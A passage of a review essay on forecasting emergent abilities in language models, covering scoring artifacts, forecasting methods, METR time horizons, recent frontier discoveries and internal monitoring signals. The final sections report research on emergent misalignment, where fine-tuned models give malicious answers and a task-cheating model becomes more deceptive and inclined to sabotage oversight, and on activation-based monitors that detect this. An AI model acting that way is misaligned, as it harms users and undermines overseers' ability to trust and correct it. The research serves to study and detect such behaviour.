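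Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of this abruptness comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent,

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
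|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although the model has been making fewer mistakes all along. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each token right 50 per cent of the time would have about a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

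Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family's multiplication and addition. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens, and with more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice.

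Another of Schaeffer and colleagues' measures may be too strict. It divides a model family's total improvement by the median step from one size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below their threshold even though the last step looks very much like a jump.

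Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they could not predict from this how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the training loss fell. The other four consisted of exam questions and mathematics problems in each language. Models of every size performed at chance on these until their loss fell to about 2.2.

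They then rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve earlier, but it got no better than 0.75. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent gets exactly that score:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

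So the early improvement came from spreading probability more evenly over the options, while the models still could not identify the right one. Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematics problems this way, so their evidence covers only two benchmarks, but Snell and colleagues, whose forecasting method comes next, later found a jump in the probability of the right answer on the English exam benchmark, MMLU, and on CommonsenseQA. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that scoring rules can create false jumps, but still reports discontinuous changes under continuous measurements. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergence as contested. The most reasonable reading is that scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

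Developers can predict a model's loss quite accurately from its size and training data, but a loss threshold is of limited use as an alarm. They can find the threshold only by using models that have already crossed it, and the figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to models trained on different text or with different tokens.

A smoother score can also change long before the ability is useful. In Billa's transformers, the log-probability of the right answer got halfway to its final value while the models still could not do the task. This happened 3 to 15 times earlier in training than the point where accuracy reached 50 per cent. Log-probability is therefore a poor way to define having an ability, but it may be a good early warning. Nobody could have used Billa's measure during training, though, because the halfway point cannot be calculated until the final value is known.

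### Fine-tuning small models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tackled the harder problem of forecasting an ability when every available model still performs at chance. They fine-tuned those models (trained them further) on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models began to succeed.

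They described the score of a model with pretraining loss L as a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the starting score, A is the steepness of the slope and E is the loss at which the ability begins to appear. They then fitted an "emergence law" for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning. They fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The earliest successful forecasts used models trained with this much less compute than the first model to show the ability:

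| Benchmark | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true value of E. This standard is fairly loose, because a small difference in nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA 2 and a difficult programming benchmark, they forecast that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that this meant a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta had not trained such a model. The other results are retrospective, since the larger OpenLLaMA models already existed. On GSM8K, one forecast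 failed between two that succeeded.

Fine-tuning alters the weights, as estimating the LLC does, so someone who can only send prompts to a model can't use this method. But the researchers judge the fine-tuned models entirely by their answers. They say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Internal measurements could help answer that.

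### Sampling many thousands of answers

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the exact pass-or-fail test and measured much smaller success rates. Their program generates answers to a question until r of them pass, then divides r by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate. If r is 1, a first success on the 20,000th attempt gives an estimate of 0.005 per cent. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question.

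If each token's loss falls with model size N in the usual way, the success rate should follow

success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

which becomes a straight line when one plots log(−log(success rate)) against log N. Hu and colleagues fitted such curves to models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On a programming test the forecast was 5.987 per cent and the result was 5.990. This was the best of four forecasts. The worst, for guessing films from emojis, was 0.311 per cent against a result of 0.261, an error of 19 per cent. The larger model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for the fit. As the amount of training text grew with model size, that is about 2.6 times the compute.

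The method needs an automatic way to check answers and doesn't yet work for multiple choice, where lucky guesses hide tiny improvements. Its most important failure involved eight tests of unusual in-context learning. On five of them, success rose faster and faster with model size, and no straight line fitted. Hu and colleagues could fit these curves afterwards but did not predict them.

Their tentative explanation is that a model may contain two circuits for the same task, which improve at different rates. To see how this could defeat a forecast, take the smallest model as size 1 and suppose that the circuits succeed with probability exp(−8 × N^(−0.1)) and exp(−20 × N^(−0.6)):

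| Relative size | Slow-improving circuit | Fast-improving circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | practically 0% |
| 5 | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 28% |

If the model uses whichever circuit works better, tests up to size 5 show only the slow one. A developer would forecast a success rate of 0.64 per cent at size 100, but the actual rate would be 28 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that forecasting such abilities reliably will require understanding the mechanism better. Although they were trying to forecast from outputs alone, their conclusion is a good argument for looking inside models. However, they admit that they tested the explanation only by fitting curves and did not look for the circuits.

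### Forecasting from other benchmarks and from rare answers

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. They gathered standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation. One, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80 per cent alone. Within a family, the main score rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They then related the few scores S of each model to its error rate e on a harder task:

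log(e / (1 − e)) ≈ β · S + α

This gives an S-shaped curve, so a slow rise at the bottom can be used to predict a steep one later. Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Since GPT-4's training compute isn't public, nobody can calculate how many times more it used than those weaker models. They also preregistered their fitted curves and promised to test them on future models. The method should work best for abilities that depend on the same few skills as the standard benchmarks, and a dangerous ability might not depend on those skills.

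*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting whether rare behaviours will appear when many more people use a finished model. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of a thousand, but ten million queries would produce about ten cases. The method estimates how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to larger numbers of queries. It assumes that the test queries resemble those that users will send. Because it forecasts the effects of more use, the method covers latent abilities but not those that further training will add.

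### The order in which models learn simple skills

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the first trillion tokens of training in models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. Models from four families learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came early, and arithmetic with several steps came late. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. The similarity between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fraction of each model's best score instead of at a fixed accuracy.

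A developer could use this order to guess which skill a new model will learn next, but not when. The result is purely behavioural, and is probably the best evidence from 2026 that the learning of elementary skills is predictable across models.

Liu and colleagues added an internal measure, the function vectors that Yin and Steinhardt also studied. They predicted a combined task's accuracy throughout training from the accuracy of tasks with similar vectors, with an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. But each prediction uses the other tasks' scores at the same training step, so it gives no advance warning. They also calculated the vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so a task has no vector until the model gets it right at least occasionally.

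### Comparison with internal signals

To compare several of these methods, we can divide the compute at which an ability appears by the compute used for the forecast. Within a single training run, this equals the ratio of training steps, because compute is proportional to the number of steps. For Hu and colleagues, it is the predicted model's compute divided by that of the largest model used in the fit.

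| Method | Lead | Forecast made beforehand? | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence law (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times | No | 13 billion parameters |
| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | about 2.6 times | Yes | 2.4 billion parameters |
| Log-probability halfway point (Billa) | 3 to 15 times | No | 151 million parameters |
| Previous-token head (Howe) | about 1.2 times | Yes | two layers |
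| Excluded loss in grokking (Nanda and colleagues) | about 6.7 times | No | one layer |

These figures come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But the internal signal with the best prospective test gave a much shorter lead than the emergence law, and the long lead in grokking was visible only in hindsight. Howe's signal was more precise, and it can show when an ability appears in a particular training run, which a forecast about model size doesn't do.

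In Billa's larger models, RankMe usually reached its lowest point after log-probability had made half of its total improvement. When Billa raised that threshold to three quarters, RankMe's low point came first in at least 78 per cent of hard cases. Accuracy was typically 30 to 65 per cent by the time log-probability reached the higher threshold.

Behavioural methods have also been tested much more on large models. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on some tasks using about a thousandth of its compute, but that smaller models had already begun to improve on those tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI did not explain its method in detail and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities.

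All the methods in the table require someone to name the ability first. The behavioural ones then need test questions, and the emergence law also needs examples for fine-tuning. Howe's alarm and excluded loss need an understanding of the mechanism as well, which is much harder to get. The LLC and crosscoders can reveal changes that nobody has named, but researchers have not shown that either gives advance warning of an ability.

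Some new abilities also depend on a way of using models that nobody has thought of yet. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with mathematics problems only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Before anyone tried such prompts, a forecast based on ordinary prompts would have missed this improvement, and a researcher studying the model's internals would have had no reason to look for it.

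## How new abilities of frontier models came to light

Since 2021, developers and outsiders have mostly discovered surprising abilities in frontier models, the most capable models of their time, by prompting them, testing them or putting them to work. No developer or evaluator seems to have publicly reported an internal signal that came before any of these eight discoveries:

| Ability | Made public | How people found it | Stage |
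|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 2022 | Researchers tried new prompts | After release, for some models |
| Long reasoning with self-correction | January 2025 | Developers read answers written during training | Before release |
| Writing working software exploits | April 2026 | The developer ran internal tests | Before release |
| Finding mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms | July 2026 | Researchers kept prompting a reluctant model | After a limited release in April |
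| Improving a bound for the Riemann zeta function | August 2026 | An employee set an open-ended problem | Before release |
| Tracing the origin of elliptic-curve seeds | October 2026 | An employee set a known puzzle | Before release |
| Finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT | October 2026 | An internal model worked on the problem | Before release |
| Solving unfamiliar interactive puzzles | November 2026 | Testers ran a public benchmark | Around release |

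The dates are those of the public announcements, and the people involved sometimes knew earlier.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The chain-of-thought prompts that Wei and colleagues studied, which ask a model to write out its reasoning, at first contained worked examples. Kojima and colleagues then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step", could be enough. This sentence raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. OpenAI was already offering that model to customers, and only the input had changed, as with the "Unreal Engine" prompt.

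Long reasoning came from a change in training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning, using an automatic check that rewarded correct answers to problems. DeepSeek had not first trained the model on examples of long reasoning, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to recheck its own steps. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The developers saw these changes in the model's outputs, and highlighted an answer in which an intermediate version stopped partway through a problem to reconsider its approach.

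An internal signal had a better chance of coming first here than in most of the other cases, because the ability grew over a long period of training and the developers could examine the model along the way. But better reasoning was the purpose of the training, and OpenAI had already announced a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so the general improvement in reasoning should not have surprised people, though the self-correction may have.

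### Software exploits and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology and security companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios's *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities.

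Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's internal testing raised more concern about the model's ability to use software flaws than about its ability to find them. Building an exploit, or working attack, often requires combining several primitives, which are smaller tricks such as a way to read memory that should be off limits. Anthropic was most concerned that the model could turn flaws into primitives and then join those into a complete attack. The researchers call this skill a "step-change" over earlier models and one of the main reasons for the model's restricted release.

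Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. In a second test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 caused a single crash, which ranks two levels below full control on a five-level severity scale.

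Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for this skill, which followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The skill was hazardous and unintended, so it is a good example of the kind of ability the 2021 agenda addressed. But Anthropic found it before release by testing for it.

Opus 4.6's two successes were a faint behavioural warning that the task was within reach, but they were too few for a forecast. If we treat successes as rare independent events, a count of two is compatible with an underlying average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. Nobody could have fitted a reliable curve to that, let alone one that predicted 181. Hu and colleagues' repeated sampling would have given a better estimate of the success rate, with many more runs, but results from a single model still don't show a trend.

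Anyone following earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would also have expected Mythos Preview to be better at hacking than previous models, though perhaps not so much better. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and it tested Mythos Preview too. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers directed it to and gave it network access. AISI describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

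### Abilities that appeared when somebody set a hard problem

Before July 2026, Claude had found errors in how programmers implemented cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic then announced that Claude could find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. It had found them in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither result had any practical effect on current computer systems.

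Willison (2026) highlighted the prompts that Anthropic's researchers used, one of which included the line "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researchers repeatedly told the model to keep looking for something new and not to switch to an easier target. An evaluator who asked once and accepted the first answer would have recorded a failure.

Something similar happened with the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Anthropic reports that the model generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound related to the function, a more modest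 result than the one he had asked for. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Few benchmarks allow a model that much work on one question, and this question had no known answer to mark against.

The elliptic-curve result answered a historical question about the origin of the "seed" numbers used to set the parameters of curves in some widely used digital signature standards. The US National Security Agency supplied the seeds in the 1990s without explaining their origin, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. A popular theory was that an agency employee had generated them from a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the company pursued the question deliberately, to settle concerns about a hidden weakness. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve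 Seeds*, adds that the Anthropic employee who posed the question to an internal model did not mention the joke-sentence theory. The model solved it in under 30 minutes.

The NIST seeds came from a program that set an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried each successive block of 20 bytes as a seed until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026) reimplemented the procedure and confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so a computer can try every possible clock setting once somebody has guessed the method. Human searchers had failed to make that guess, which was the hard part, even though Valsorda had offered a bounty three years earlier. It is still unclear why the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

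In the same month, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm without human input. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Checking every combination can take 2^n steps, but the new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI's AI reached the same conclusion in work the company released on 26 October. Most researchers had believed that no such algorithm existed, so test designers could hardly have included this question in a benchmark.

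It is hard to say when the abilities behind these striking achievements first appeared. An older model might also have traced the seeds if someone had asked it to. To show that earlier models lack an ability, researchers have to give them the same problem with the same amount of time and encouragement. They have seldom had reason to do this for mathematical discoveries that are only a month old. Without that comparison, we don't know when the ability emerged, so we can't tell whether an internal signal came before it.

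### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one. ARC Prize verified the scores.

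This is the clearest onset in the table because the rise was public and the test existed in advance. The March score showed that models lacked the ability, but not how soon they would gain it. As Schaeffer and colleagues explained, all-or-nothing marking can give a model that is close to success the same near-zero score as one that is far from it.

The two November scores came from the same model but differed by almost 30 points because the software around it was different. A signal read from the weights would have been identical in both tests. It might have shown that the model could learn to play, but accurately forecasting either score would also have required knowing which set-up the testers would use.

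### METR's time horizons

Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 go from too hard to too easy within months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure meant to last longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, regardless of how long the model needs.

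METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has each model attempt every task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and H is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

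chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1, the model would have an 80 per cent chance on a 3-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 48-hour one.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so people can extrapolate them. In January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came only two and a half months after its predecessor, and Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December.

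The estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, though, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the long-run pace of one doubling about every 196 days, a five-hour horizon would have grown to about six and a half hours in that time, which is inside the interval. So METR's data were too imprecise to show whether Opus 4.6 was well above the trend or close to it. Cotra relied more on the individual results. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

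The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) said in January that its suite contained relatively few of these for the newest models. In March, in a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. The fitted curve was also sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the curve and lengthen the estimated 50 per cent horizon. Reasonable alternative curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent, which would reduce 12 hours to about 8. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

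METR replaced the suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new, harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The 27-hour figure is much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to the March revision, but the tasks had changed, so it would be unfair to score either forecast on it.

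*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that scales all the horizons equally does not change their ratios. The chart is therefore a better guide to the pace of progress than to what any one model can do.

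In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family could cross the first range quickly, and extrapolating from that pace would overestimate its progress through the second.

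Time horizons give some advance warning. Cotra publicly stated a forecast, with a range, before the models existed, and no one has done as much with an internal signal at this scale. But a horizon is an average over many tasks, so although it could suggest that models would soon manage a day's work in software, it could not have shown that browser exploits in particular would rise from 2 successes to 181.

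### High scores and ordinary work

Behavioural tests can miss an ability, but they can also suggest one that a model lacks in practice. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic marking, unlike most jobs, and METR warns that models do worse on messier work.

The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as code and mathematics, so progress there may not carry over to work such as choosing a research direction.

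The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap. It combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability, and in November it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Treating a record index score as a sign that models could replace Epoch's researchers would have been a false alarm.

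METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to check for runs in which the model cheated. It doesn't evaluate every notable release, and at one point its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. An hour-long measurement of a model's internals that predicted something developers care about could be useful even if it came no earlier in training, because the result would be ready first.

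### Why the absence of public cases is weak evidence

The eight cases do not show that internal signals would have failed to reveal the new abilities. Interpretability researchers mostly work on finished models, so they had few chances to find an ability first, and nobody knew of a precursor to writing exploits or attacking ciphers.

A rough calculation shows how little the absence proves. Suppose researchers had monitored suitable internal signals in one case in ten, that the signal came first in half of those, and that the company published half of its successes. These figures are invented, but they give a public example in 2.5 per cent of cases, and the chance of seeing none in eight is

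0.975⁸ ≈ 0.82

If researchers had monitored internals in every case, the same assumptions would give 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The absence would then be much stronger evidence. Outsiders don't know which situation is closer to the truth, though the first seems more likely.

Outsiders also don't know how much companies keep private. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR disclosed in the assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A company with a measurement that reliably predicted what a half-trained model would learn might well keep it secret for the same reason. The assessment concerned the pace of research and is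 no evidence that Anthropic has such a measurement.

Publication favours behavioural discoveries in other ways. A solved mathematical problem or a working exploit is easy to explain, and outsiders can often check it, as Valsorda did with the seeds. A change in an internal measurement before a benchmark score rises is harder to explain and to announce. Companies also choose which achievements to publicise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores, but abilities that improved slowly, or that nobody thought to test, are much less likely to attract attention. The eight cases are therefore a sample of impressive results, and these may not be the abilities that would be most dangerous to miss.

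Anthropic found the exploit skill before releasing Mythos Preview and had time to restrict access, so an earlier signal from the model's internals would have helped mainly by giving the company more time to prepare. The cipher attacks are a more promising target for internal methods, because evidence that the model could do more than its first answers suggested would have been useful even after training had ended.

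## Internal signals in large models: misalignment after fine-tuning and awareness of being tested

In two areas, researchers have found changes inside large models that a standard behavioural test missed or understated. One involves a tendency to give malicious answers after certain kinds of training, and the other involves a model's recognition that someone may be testing it. These are the strongest known candidates for internal signals that appear in large models before behavioural tests detect a change, but they are only indirect evidence about emergent capabilities because neither involves a new skill.

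### The discovery of emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by examining a model's answers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. The team tested its models with 44 such prompts, and another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers. Answers counted as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent towards people or encouraged illegal or unethical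 acts.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a close relative of the crosscoders that Ge and colleagues trained. Its dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from ordinary pretraining text. For each feature i, they calculated

rise = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

over the 44 prompts. They took 1,000 features with large rises and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

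new activation = old activation + c × dᵢ

A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c suppresses it. Ten features had especially strong control over misalignment, and the strongest of them had the tenth-largest rise. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training by having it play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

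Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal.

### A feature that rose while the test score was zero

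Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. The model became misaligned when a quarter of the health advice examples were bad, and mildly misaligned when three quarters of the code examples were bad. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the examples (300) were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

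This is the best public example of an internal signal in a large model changing before a behavioural test result does. The lead differs in kind from those in the earlier experiments because each mixture produced a separate model. The comparison shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the test does. It doesn't show that the feature rises earlier in the same training run, so it can't be used to calculate a lead time.

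It is also hard to say whether the rise at 5 per cent was an early warning or a false alarm, because the model passed the test. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained another model to cheat on programming tasks. Its toxic persona feature rose although it scored zero on the main misalignment test. Other behavioural tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, which suggests that the feature can be informative even when the main test score is zero.

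The test may have been too weak to catch rare malicious answers. Hu and colleagues' repeated sampling might have revealed a small rise at 5 per cent too, and would be a fairer comparison with the internal signal than a score from 44 prompts.

The change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others across all the models Wang and colleagues examined. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because they had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. However, they report that ranking with a single misaligned model puts the same features at the top.

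A developer looking for unforeseen problems wouldn't have the 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 with the largest rises. Someone who read through those 100 could have noticed the toxic persona without already suspecting that the model was misaligned. This comes closer than almost anything else to the 2021 hope of detecting what nobody had thought to test. However, the next step, checking which features cause misbehaviour, still used a test of the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues don't know how well it would work without one.

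They also describe their case as a relatively easy one. Other researchers had already identified the behaviour, a grader could spot it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was probably among the biggest changes inside the model. In a long training run that changes thousands of things in the model at once, the same feature might rank much lower. After training that rewarded bad answers, some of OpenAI's reasoning models also sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, so anyone with access to that text could see the problem.

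### Monitoring a fine-tuning run

To get a warning during training, developers need a signal that takes little compute to calculate at every checkpoint. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed persona vectors for this purpose. A persona vector is the direction in which a model's activations move when the model displays a trait, such as being evil. Developers can check how far fine-tuning shifts the model's activations in that direction.

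*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* extends the idea to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, the researchers wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each with 30 questions. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations to get h, and calculated

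drift = (h now · d) − (h at the start · d)

If activations had only two dimensions, d were (0.6, 0.8), and h moved from (2, 1) to (1, 3), the dot product of h and d would rise from 2.0 to 3.0, a drift of 1.0. A statistical model estimates the share of misaligned answers from the seven drifts, and the monitor flags any checkpoint where the estimate is above 6 per cent.

The researchers fitted the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This gave 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous by the behavioural test. They compared the seven traits with other inputs:

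| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven-trait monitor had an AUROC of 0.989, so it would rank a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint above a randomly chosen safe one 98.9 per cent of the time. The persona vector flagged nearly as many dangerous checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones. The trait-space team used its own version of this rival method, so the false-alarm figure may understate how well persona vectors can perform.

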